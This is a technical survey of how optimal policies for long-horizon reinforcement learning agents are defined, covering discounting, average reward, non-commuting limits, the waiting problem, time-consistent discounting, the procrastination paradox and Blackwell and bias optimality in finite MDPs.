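# The order of limits in defining optimal long-horizon agents

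## Horizons, discount factors and the order of limits

In the simplest sense, an agent that receives a reward at each step is optimal when no other way of acting would earn more total reward. This definition is complete for a task of fifty steps but fails for an agent with no fixed stopping point, because the total can grow without bound. An agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns ½ at every step both have infinite totals, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the two standard solutions to around 1960. Ronald Howard examined the average reward per step, and David Blackwell examined discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight and which Richard Bellman had studied earlier.

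Both repairs bring in a limit. The average over an endless run is the limit of averages over longer and longer finite runs, and a discounted sum weights near and far rewards equally only in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Learning adds another limit, since an agent that does not know its environment needs time to explore it. Such limits do not always commute, so taking them in a different order can change the best achievable value or the policy that achieves it, and in some problems it leaves no optimal policy.

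### Agents, environments and policies

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a very general form of it. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. The environment is a rule that gives a probability for each next observation and reward, after every history and action. Leike's example is a robot whose actions drive its motors, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to this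 range without changing which policies are optimal.

A general environment's response can depend on anything in its past, while in a Markov decision process (MDP) the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. For example, a row of slot machines with fixed odds is an MDP with a single state. An MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions. A policy is stationary when it applies the same rule at every step and that rule depends only on the present state.

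### Total, average and discounted reward

If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total reward to horizon m is r₁ + … + r_m, and the average reward is that total divided by m. For a fixed m, the two rank policies identically. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points to two drawbacks of this approach. The designer often does not know m in advance, because how long people let a system run depends on how well it performs. The average also does not depend on whether the rewards come early or late, which is tolerable for a finite m but can be disastrous for an infinite one.

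Discounting deals with both. Choose a discount factor γ below one and multiply each reward by γ for every step of delay. The normalised discounted value is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ normalizes the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). A constant reward r then has value r, and values for different discount factors are on the same scale. Kim and Lee (2026) define the agent's return this way in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

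The discount factor γ can also be read as a survival probability. Suppose the process stops permanently with probability 1 − γ after every step. The reward at step k then counts only if the process survives that long, which has probability γ^(k−1), so the expected total is exactly the discounted sum before normalisation. The expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) concludes that a discounted problem over infinite time is really a problem that ends, with probability one, at some finite but unknown time. Letting m grow and letting γ approach one therefore both lengthen the process's lifetime, which is known in advance in the first case and random in the second.

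The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discounted agent looks. After h steps, the share of the weight still to come is γ^h. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the point where this share falls to one half, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, rounded up. As γ approaches one, this is about 0.69/(1 − γ), so the effective horizon is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Kim and Lee define an effective horizon that leaves out at most a chosen fraction η of the weight, so ignoring everything beyond it changes the value by at most η.

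| Discount factor γ | Steps that carry half the weight | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

With a constant discount factor γ, the effective horizon does not change as the agent ages. If γ = 0.95, the agent looks about 14 steps ahead at both its first step and its millionth. Discount sequences whose weights do not shrink by a constant factor can behave differently. Whatever the value of γ, some task will need a longer horizon. In Hutter's illustration, an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. This is a reason to move γ towards one and ask what happens in the limit.

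### When the average has no limit

The average reward, or gain, is the limit of the m-step average as m grows. It need not exist, even when every reward is 0 or 1. Hutter's example is a sequence of runs, each twice as long as the one before:

1, 00, 1111, 00000000, …

The running average at the ends of the first six runs, after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 steps, is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31 and 1/3. Each run of zeros lowers the average to exactly one third, and the next run of ones raises it again to a little above two thirds. The average does not converge, because every new run is about as long as all the earlier runs combined.

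Such a sequence still has a lower average and an upper average. The lower average is the limit inferior of the running averages, the smallest value they keep returning to, which here is 1/3. The upper average is the limit superior, the largest such value, which here is 2/3. The choice between them can change which sequence ranks higher. A steady alternation 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, so it is better than the doubling runs by the lower average and worse by the upper average.

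A simple environment can produce this. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) uses an MDP with one state and two actions, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. The agent can generate the doubling runs through its own choice of actions. That would be a poor policy, since always taking the second action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but a definition of "optimal" has to compare the best policy with every other policy, including poor ones.

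If policies can be random, the definition must also specify whether to average over chance before or after taking the limit. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start and plays the doubling runs on heads and their mirror image, 0, 11, 0000, …, on tails. The expected running average is ½ at every step, so the limit of the expectations exists. But whichever way the coin falls, the agent's actual running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Its expected lower average is therefore 1/3 and its expected upper average is 2/3. Grand-Clément and colleagues list four definitions of average reward that differ in this way.

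All four agree for stationary policies in a finite MDP, and there the normalised discounted value also tends to the average reward as γ goes to one. These results can fail for non-stationary policies, which change their rule over time. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also has to allow for this, because the share of time such a policy spends on each state and action need not converge.

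The doubling runs have no limiting value under discounting either. *Linear Programming Formulations of Deterministic Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems* (2017) restates the result that, for any bounded sequence of rewards, if either the long-run average or the limit of the normalised discounted value exists, then so does the other, and the two are equal. The doubling runs have no long-run average, so their discounted value has no limit. That value is 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …, and as γ approaches one it keeps oscillating around ½, by less than 0.003 either way. An observer who checked only one discount factor close to one would take the value to be ½ and miss the oscillation.

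### One calculation in two orders

The simplest case of limits that do not commute needs no choice of action at all. Let the reward be 1 at every step and stop counting after m steps, but keep the factor 1 − γ. The value is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)) = 1 − γ^m.

The value of the same rewards depends on which limit is taken first. For any fixed γ below 1, the term γ^m vanishes as m goes to infinity and the value tends to 1, so it remains 1 when γ then goes to 1. If γ goes to 1 first, γ^m tends to 1 and the value tends to 0 for every fixed m, so it remains 0 when m then goes to infinity.

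Taking the limits in m and γ together can give any value between 0 and 1. If the cut-off m grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so that m = c/(1 − γ), the value tends to 1 − e^(−c), which is about 0.63 when c = 1. The result depends on whether the cut-off lies far beyond the effective horizon, far short of it, or at a fixed multiple of it.

This discrepancy is an artefact of normalisation. The factor 1 − γ normalises an infinite stream, but the truncated stream carries only a fraction 1 − γ^m of the total weight. Dividing by that fraction gives the constant reward a value of 1 for every m and γ, so both orders of limits agree. Leike's definitions already include this correction, because he treats a finite horizon as a discount function with its own normaliser. Kim and Lee keep the factor 1 − γ in their truncated return, but this does no harm because they hold γ fixed and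 can make the cut-off as late as the required accuracy demands.

Other discrepancies remain after the correction. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, describes every criterion by a list of weights that sum to one, so finite averages and discounted values are both normalised from the start. When the agent has no choices, the theorem on bounded sequences applies and the two limits agree wherever they exist. They can differ when the agent does have choices, as in a problem Renault cites, constructed by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin in 1992, where the best m-step averages converge to one number and the best discounted values to another.

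The order of limits matters when an agent chooses its policy because "best" means a maximum over policies, and a maximum need not commute with a limit. If the maximum comes first, the agent may use a different policy for every m or every γ, suited to how that criterion weights rewards over time. If the limit comes first, the agent must use a single policy for all of them. The order therefore determines what the policy may depend on; for example, it can depend on having exactly a million steps, rather than just a great many, only if the maximum comes first.

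### Three limits and two questions

Three quantities go to a limit in this subject. Two of them are the horizon m, where we study the best average over m steps as m goes to infinity, and the discount factor γ, which goes to one. These two limits change only how much of the future counts, and in both cases the agent may know its environment perfectly.

The remaining limit is in elapsed time, for an agent that has to learn. With the discount factor fixed, one compares the agent's expected value after each history with the best value available from that history, and checks whether the gap closes as time passes. Kim and Lee use a version that allows a margin of ε, requiring that with probability one the gap eventually stays within any tolerance slightly above ε. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current history, the gap can become small even after heavy early losses, including ones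 the agent can never recover.

For each of these limits, we can ask whether the optimal values converge and whether the optimal policies converge to something good. The first does not imply the second. In a finite MDP, both hold as γ goes to one. The values converge to the best average reward, and some policy is Blackwell optimal, which *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) defines in the standard way as optimal for every discount factor above some threshold.

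With infinitely many actions, the two orders of limits can give different answers. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities to lower the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward turns it into a problem for an ordinary agent. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward and leaves it at each step with a probability α that it chooses. When it leaves, it receives a permanent reward of 1 per step with probability 1 − α and a permanent reward of 0 otherwise. A small α makes the good outcome nearly certain but means a wait of about 1/α steps. For a discount factor γ, the best choice is α = √(1−γ) / (1 + √(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99 the agent should leave with probability 0.091 per step, which gives a normalised value of 0.82. At γ = 0.9999 the probability is 0.0099 and the value is 0.98.

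So the optimal values converge to 1. The optimal policies converge to α = 0, but an agent with α = 0 never leaves the starting state and never earns anything. No policy maximizes the average reward, because every positive α earns an average of 1 − α and a smaller positive α would earn more. The agent can still settle for a small positive α, such as 0.01, which earns an average of 0.99.

*Asymptotic Properties of Optimal Trajectories in Dynamic Programming* (Sorin, Venel and Vigeral, 2010) makes a related distinction between an asymptotic approach, which studies the limit of the values, and a uniform approach, which looks for policies that do well over all long horizons at once. In the uniform approach, for any small tolerance, a single policy must come within that tolerance of the limit value in every sufficiently long problem, which is how *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) defines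 the uniform value. This condition does not require the optimal policies to converge, but it is stronger than convergence of the values, and some problems whose values converge have no such policy.

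## When the limit of optimal policies is a bad policy

Optimal policies can converge to a worthless one even when the agent has only two actions, provided the environment can count steps. Hutter describes a simple case in which the agent, at each step, either waits and receives no reward or stops waiting. The first time it stops, at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and it receives nothing afterwards. The reward is 0.5 for stopping at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

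### The waiting problem

If the agent knows that exactly m steps count, it should stop at step m and collect (m − 1)/m. As m grows, the best stopping step moves later, and the optimal policies converge to the policy of waiting at every step. That policy earns 0, although the agent could have earned any amount below 1. Without a horizon, the problem has no optimal policy, because stopping one step later always earns slightly more. Choosing the stopping step at random doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

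With discounting, stopping at step k has value γ^(k−1)(k − 1)/k. (This omits the factor 1 − γ because the reward comes only once, so the factor would push every value to 0 as γ goes to 1.) Postponing from k to k + 1 discounts the reward by another factor of γ but raises it from (k − 1)/k to k/(k + 1). The value increases when γk² > k² − 1, or equivalently when k < 1/√(1−γ).

| Discount factor γ | Best step to stop | Reward collected | Discounted value |
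|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 (a tie) | 0.90 or 0.91 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 (a tie) | 0.99 | 0.980 |

The optimal values approach 1, while the optimal policies again approach waiting for ever, which is worth 0 at every γ. The policies approach this at different speeds in the two limits. An agent with exactly 100 steps waits until the last one. An agent with γ = 0.99, whose expected lifetime is also 100 steps, waits only about 10, because each further step of delay reduces its expected reward by one per cent.

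Averaged over an endless run, the single reward comes to 0 per step under every policy, so the average-reward criterion ranks all policies equally. Suppose instead that an agent that stops at step k receives (k − 1)/k at every step from k onwards. The normalised discounted value is unchanged, so the best steps and values in the table still hold. For a horizon of m steps, the best stopping step is about √(m+1), which is step 10 when m is 99, for an average of 0.82, and step 100 when m is 9,999, for an average of 0.98. Stopping at k gives a long-run average of 1 − 1/k, and no policy reaches 1.

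An optimal policy exists again if we change the rules slightly and let the agent go back to waiting after it collects a reward. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) discusses an example of this from Martin Puterman's textbook. In state i, the agent can collect 1 − 1/i and stay, or wait and move to state i + 1 for no reward. A deterministic stationary policy earns an average of 0 if it always waits, or 1 − 1/i if it stays in state i. But an agent that collects i times in each state i before moving on has an average that tends to 1, the best possible. This policy needs memory because the agent has to count its collections in each state.

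Hutter summarizes these problems by saying that immortal agents are lazy, but the agent in his other example never stops working. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for √l consecutive days can then take l days of holiday. Each day of work gives a reward of 0, and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1. If the agent lives for m days, its best plan is to work for s days and then rest for s², where s + s² = m. An agent that lives for 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100, and one that lives for 10,100 days works for 100 and rests for 10,000. As m goes to infinity, so does s, so in the limit the agent works forever and its total reward is 0.

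Here, though, the agent can do very well without knowing m. It can work for 1 day and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After n rounds it has spent a fraction 3/(2n + 4) of its days at work, about 1.5% after a hundred rounds, so its average reward tends to 1. An average-optimal policy therefore exists, but the limit of the finite-horizon optimal policies is not average-optimal.

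Economists met the same difficulty in the theory of saving. In the 1960s Koopmans showed that an economy has no optimal growth path if it gives later utility enough extra weight. He used optimal plans for finite periods to explain why. The longer a growing population saves, the larger the eventual burst of consumption, so it is always better to postpone the burst. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

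### Why the value jumps

We need a distance between policies to say that they converge. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines it as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which the two policies can act differently, so policies that agree for longer are closer. Stopping at step k and waiting for ever agree for k − 1 steps, so the distance between them shrinks to zero as k grows. But the undiscounted value of stopping at step k tends to 1, while the value of waiting for ever is 0. The undiscounted value of a policy is therefore discontinuous at waiting for ever.

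With γ fixed below one, the limit of optimal policies can't be a bad policy. Two policies that agree for the first t steps have normalised values within γ^t of each other, because γ^t is the share of the discount weight that falls after those steps. So value is a continuous function of the policy for each γ below one. But as γ rises, policies must agree for more steps to guarantee a given accuracy, and at γ = 1 no finite number of steps is enough.

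The same bound makes it safe to let the horizon grow while γ stays fixed, because a policy that is optimal for m steps comes within γ^m of the best infinite-horizon value. In the waiting problem with γ = 0.99, an agent stops at step 5 if its horizon is 5 and at step 10 if its horizon is 10. Longer horizons change nothing, except that stopping at step 11 is as good as stopping at step 10. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) gives a similar result for objectives that depend on the whole distribution of accumulated reward, not just its mean. If the set of actions is compact and the objective varies smoothly enough with the distribution, every limit point of the N-stage optimal policies is optimal for the infinite horizon.

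The discontinuity also makes the usual step-by-step test of a policy unreliable. In dynamic programming, an action is optimal if its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards equals the best value available now. In the undiscounted waiting problem, the best value available is 1 at every step, since the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. Waiting preserves this value, while stopping at step k yields only (k − 1)/k. Waiting is therefore the only action that ever passes the test, and an agent that follows the test earns nothing because it never stops. Passing the test ensures only that the agent never gives up value. With discounting and bounded rewards, the value still to come, discounted to the start, shrinks to zero, so an agent that never gives up value must have collected it.

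### When an optimal policy exists

The standard proof that an optimal policy exists combines continuity with compactness. A set of policies is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lattimore and Hutter obtain compactness by assuming finitely many actions and observations. For every t, there are then finitely many ways to act over the first t steps, so any infinite sequence of policies contains infinitely many that agree over those steps. Without that assumption, an optimal policy may not exist even for a single step. For example, if an agent names a positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, it could always have received more by naming a larger number.

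For continuity, they assume that the expected remaining reward goes to zero over time under every policy. Any discount weights with a finite sum satisfy this in every environment. Without discounting, the assumption restricts the environment, but as written it is too weak. The undiscounted waiting problem satisfies it, because each policy collects at most one reward and nothing afterwards, yet the problem has no optimal policy. The proof requires the remaining reward to vanish uniformly, so that after some late step it is small under all policies at once. Geometric discounting guarantees this, since at most γ^t remains after t steps under any policy.

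An optimal policy can exist even if the value is not continuous, as long as the value never drops suddenly in the limit. If waiting forever gave a reward of 2, for example, the value would jump up in the limit, and waiting forever would be optimal. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses a one-sided condition of this sort for problems with infinitely many states and actions, such as deciding how much stock to order. Costs must be bounded below, and for any compact set of states, the state–action pairs whose cost does not exceed a given level must form a compact set. If transition probabilities also vary continuously with the state and action, some stationary policy is optimal for the discounted problem.

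Even with discounting, an optimal policy may not exist if the set of permitted policies is not compact. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent must reach a target with probability one at the lowest discounted cost. Staying where it is incurs no cost. The agent may leave with any probability δ > 0 per step, because it then reaches the target eventually, and a smaller δ lowers the discounted cost by delaying it. In the limit, δ = 0, the agent never leaves, which violates the constraint. No permitted policy is therefore optimal, even though the cost is continuous.

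In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) needed an existence result for AIXI, Hutter's incomputable ideal Bayesian agent. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments, gives more prior weight to simpler ones and maximises its expected discounted reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace that reward with a utility function over entire histories. Restricting the environment would defeat the purpose of such a general agent, so they restrict the utility function instead. For any infinite history, the lowest and highest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must both converge to its own utility as n grows.

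Discounted reward satisfies the continuity condition. The undiscounted waiting problem, which serves as a warning, violates it at the history of endless waiting. However large n is, the utilities of histories that begin with n waits range from 0 to just under 1, so the gap between the lowest and highest doesn't shrink to zero. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history and then nothing, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. Under that interpretation, finite histories need utilities too, and the continuity condition also covers them. With finitely many actions and percepts, the space of histories is compact, so an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous.

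### Horizons that move with the agent

A designer who doesn't know the lifetime m might let the agent look a fixed number of steps ahead from its current step, as chess programs often do. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the waiting problem, stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1), and the agent counts only rewards from the present step and the next. At step 1 it can take 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns 0, even though defining this agent involves no limit. An agent that looks a thousand steps ahead also waits forever, whereas one that looks only at the present step takes 1/2 immediately.

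This agent never carries out its own plan because its preferences are inconsistent over time. At step 1 it wants to stop at step 2, but at step 2 it no longer does. People show a similar reversal when they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it gives the remaining rewards at any later step are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. A fixed lifetime m meets this condition, but a moving window does not, because step 3 has no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. Among weights that depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting is consistent, a result they trace to Robert Strotz in 1955. Weights that depend on the agent's age can also be consistent, including some that give it a growing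 horizon.

If an agent's weights change little in total over time, it loses little value. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured by the agent's initial weights, is at most the sum of these changes. If a geometric discounter ignores everything more than h steps ahead, the bound is at most 2γ^h in normalised value, or about 0.02 for γ = 0.99 and h = 459. In the waiting problem, h = 2 is enough for the agent to act as it would with unlimited foresight. At γ = 0.99, it waits as long as one more step is worth it and stops at step 10 or 11.

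An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. For the two-step window, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two equilibria from which no later self would want to deviate. In one, the agent would stop at any odd step; in the other, at any even step. Each self waits if the next one will stop, and stops if the next one won't. The first self prefers the even-step equilibrium, which yields a reward of 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agent with a window of h steps can get h/(h + 1), so a longer horizon now helps. But the agent must know exactly how its preferences will change, and must choose among several equilibria.

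### The procrastination paradox

In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a related puzzle about trust. There is one agent for each time step, and each can press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press or have proved that a later agent will. Because the first agent trusts the second's proofs, it concludes that a later agent will press, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody presses.

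Unlike in the waiting problem, delay gains nothing here, so pressing at step 1 is optimal, and so is pressing at any later step. The reasoning of Yudkowsky's agents fails because each agent's confidence depends on the next one's, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses. These agents know their successors' rule but draw a false conclusion from it, whereas the agent with a moving horizon wrongly predicts that its next self will follow its plan.

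A post on the Alignment Forum, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, reproduces the failure with probabilities in place of proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose each agent must press if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will, and otherwise may press or not. If the probability that agent i or a later one presses were below 1, the probability for the agents after i would be below 1 too. Agent i would then have to press, so the first probability would be 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 to an eventual press at every step, and it can do so consistently even if no agent ever presses.

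A proposal mentioned in the post requires sufficiently late actions to have only a small effect on utility, which is again a continuity condition. With a discount factor γ below one, pressing now is worth 1 and any later press is worth at most γ, so the first agent presses whatever it believes about the others. One reply in the discussion instead proposes ordering the agents so that every chain of successors ends, which blocks the circular argument. Later research on trust between successive agents has moved away from proofs, partly because a consistent formal theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time.

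### Remedies

The least demanding remedy is to accept a policy whose value is within a small ε of the best attainable. In Hutter's waiting problem, the agent can achieve this by stopping at the first step at or after 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, it stops at step 100 and receives 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best total for every horizon of 100 steps or more. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024) restates Donald Ornstein's general result that if rewards are never negative and there are countably many states, then for every ε some stationary policy earns at least 1 − ε times the optimal total from every starting state.

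Another reason to accept an ε-optimal policy is that it is easier to compute. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), no algorithm can arrive at AIXI's exact policy, even if it can keep revising its answer before settling on one. Such an algorithm does exist for an ε-optimal version of AIXI. However, the choice of ε is arbitrary. In the waiting problem, a smaller ε always gives a better policy, so there is no best ε, and a designer who looks for one faces the same problem again.

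Fixing γ implicitly sets ε too. An agent with discount factor γ stops near step 1/√(1−γ) and gives up about √(1−γ) of the undiscounted reward, so γ = 0.9999 amounts to ε = 0.01. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early work by Hutter, objects that every way of damping future rewards introduces some time-scale, and recommends using the true lifetime if it is known. But with a hard horizon, an agent that expects 1,000 steps and gets 999 earns nothing, while stopping ten steps early would have reduced its reward by about 0.00001. If the process does have some chance of ending at each step, γ is a property of the environment and the time-scale is no longer arbitrary.

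Discounting also relies on bounded rewards. If stopping at step k gave a reward of 2^k, an agent with γ = 0.9 would still wait for ever, because each step of delay would multiply the discounted value by 1.8. A deeper objection concerns what the agent ought to value. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant asks whether a flourishing civilisation that died out after some finite time could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who answers no has a discontinuous utility function, and discounting would then change the goal to make an optimal policy exist.

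The remaining option is to restrict the environment to finitely many states and actions. This excludes the waiting problem, which needs infinitely many states because its reward depends on how many steps have passed. It also leaves only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there can't be an endless sequence of new best policies among them as the horizon grows or γ approaches one.

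## Average reward and Blackwell optimality in finite environments

In a finite MDP, some stationary policy always achieves the best average reward. But many policies may achieve it, and some are plainly worse than others. In the 1960s David Blackwell and Arthur Veinott developed finer comparisons, based on how policies perform as γ approaches one. A single choice among four reward streams can separate the main criteria.

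| Choice | Rewards | Gain | Bias | Total over m steps (m ≥ 2) | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 2 | m + 2 | 1/(1−γ) + 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | −1 | m − 1 | 1/(1−γ) − 1 |
| C | 10, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1 | 2 | m + 2 | 1/(1−γ) + 2 − 2(1−γ) |

This MDP has four states: the start, a state that gives 1 forever, a state that gives 0 forever, and an intermediate state where D collects its reward of 3. The agent has a choice only at the start, so there are four deterministic stationary policies. The discounted totals omit the factor 1 − γ, which would shrink the differences between A, B and D to zero as γ goes to one.

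C is the best choice for a short-sighted agent, and it beats A until γ passes 7/8, where 1/(1−γ) reaches 8. For every larger γ, A is the only best choice, and it leads D by 2(1 − γ). An agent that counts m steps prefers C up to m = 7 and is indifferent between A, C and D at m = 8. For every larger m, A and D tie for best. So A and D are both optimal as the horizon grows, but only A is optimal as γ approaches one.

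### Gain and bias

A policy is gain optimal if, from every starting state, its average reward is at least as high as any other policy's. A, B and D are all gain optimal. B earns 3 less than A on the first step and never makes up the difference, but a single step doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that reward gathered in any finite time doesn't affect the average. B would still be gain optimal if it began with a billion steps without reward.

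Lewis and Puterman make the same complaint in *Bias Optimality*, using the example of a warehouse manager who knows several reordering rules with the lowest average cost. The manager could follow any rule for a finite time, then switch to one of these, and still achieve the lowest average cost. The criterion is even less useful for a task that ends. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the usual way to model such a task, with a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Every policy that is sure to finish then has a gain of 0, however well it does the task.

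The bias of a policy measures what the average leaves out. It is the sum, over all steps, of the expected reward minus the gain. For A this is (3 − 1) + 0 + 0 + … = 2. With chance involved, the sum usually has infinitely many non-zero terms. The lecture notes *Optimality Conditions & Classification of Average Cost MDPs* give the example of a policy that moves between two states, with a payment of 1 per step in the first and 2 in the second. The notes treat the payments as costs, but the calculation is the same for rewards. The policy leaves the first state with probability 0.2 per step and the second with probability 0.4, so it spends two thirds of its time in the first state and has a gain of 4/3. Its bias is −5/9 from the first state and 10/9 from the second. Starting in the second state therefore gives 5/3 more total expected reward, because the expected reward is higher by 1 on the first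 step, 0.4 on the second, 0.16 on the third and so on.

If a policy moves through its states in a fixed cycle, the running sums of reward minus gain may not converge. For example, the reward stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … has a gain of 1, so these sums are 1, 0, 1, 0, …. In such cases the bias is the long-run average of the sums, which is ½ here.

A policy is bias optimal if it is gain optimal and, from every starting state, has the highest bias of all gain-optimal policies. In the example, this removes B and leaves A and D. C has the highest bias of all, but its lower gain rules it out.

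The optimality equations in the lecture notes apply the two comparisons in this order. An action must first preserve the best attainable gain. It must then maximise the immediate reward plus the bias from the next state among the actions that preserve that gain. The gain condition rules out C, because C leads to a state with a gain of 0. A scores 3 + 0, D scores 1 + 2 and B scores 0 + 0. Without the gain condition, the agent would choose C for its score of 10 + 0.

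The bias can also distinguish between policies that have no passing early phase. Dewanto and Gallagher state that gain optimality is already the most selective criterion when every policy keeps returning to every state, but a two-state example contradicts this. Suppose the agent has two options in the first state. It can earn 1.5 per step and leave with probability ½, or earn 1.25 per step and leave with probability ¼. The second state gives no reward and always sends the agent back. An average cycle lasts three steps and earns 3 under the first option, and lasts five steps and earns 5 under the second. Both options therefore have a gain of 1, and both keep returning to the two states forever. But their biases from the first state are 1/3 and 1/5, and the first option has the higher discounted value there for every γ above zero. It collects more reward early but later visits the unrewarded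 state more often. Lewis and Puterman describe this effect as a discounting implicit in the bias.

### Expanding the discounted value

The gain and the bias both appear in the discounted value when γ is close to one. Write the expected reward t steps after the start as g + d_t, where g is the gain and d_t is the departure from it. The constant part contributes g/(1 − γ), and the departures contribute d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …, which tends to the bias as γ goes to one. So for any stationary policy in a finite MDP,

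discounted total = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. Gain takes priority over bias because 1/(1 − γ) grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. A's gain is 1 higher than C's, but C's bias is 8 higher than A's, so A overtakes C exactly when 1/(1 − γ) passes 8.

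The vanishing terms have a regular form too. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to γ. Then γ = 1/(1 + ρ), and expanding each power of 1/(1 + ρ) by the binomial series gives, for small ρ,

γ × discounted total = g/ρ + y₀ + y₁ρ + y₂ρ² + …

This is a Laurent series, a power series that also allows negative powers. The coefficient y₀ is the bias. The next is y₁ = −(d₀ + 2d₁ + 3d₂ + …), and in general

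y_n = (−1)ⁿ × the sum over t of C(n + t, n) d_t,

where C(n + t, n) is the binomial coefficient. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, obtain the same coefficients without any discounting. Each coefficient after the bias is the bias the policy would have if the reward in every state were replaced by minus the previous coefficient. They read y₁ as a penalty on lateness, because it multiplies a surplus by −1 on the first step, −2 on the second and so on. A's surplus of 2 comes on the first step, which gives y₁ = −2. D's surplus of 2 comes on the second, which gives y₁ = −4.

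| Order n | Quantity compared | A | B | C | D | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Gain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A, B, D |
| 0 | Bias | 2 | −1 | 10 | 2 | A, D |
| 1 | y₁ | −2 | 1 | −10 | −4 | A |

Each order breaks only the ties left by earlier orders, so B, for instance, stays eliminated even though it has the highest y₁.

Veinott turned the list of coefficients into a family of criteria in 1969. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every starting state and every other policy π,

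(discounted total of π* − discounted total of π) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

has a lower limit of at least zero as γ goes to one. For n = −1 this multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, so only differences in gain survive. For n = 0 the difference is left as it is, and a policy qualifies if its shortfall against every rival vanishes. D qualifies, since it trails A by only 2(1 − γ), while B trails by 3. For n = 1 the criterion magnifies the difference by 1/(1 − γ). D's shortfall then becomes 2 and D fails.

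Terminology varies. Blackwell called 0-discount optimal policies "nearly optimal", and other writers call them "1-optimal" or "bias optimal". Cao and Zhang number the gain as order 0 and the bias as order 1.

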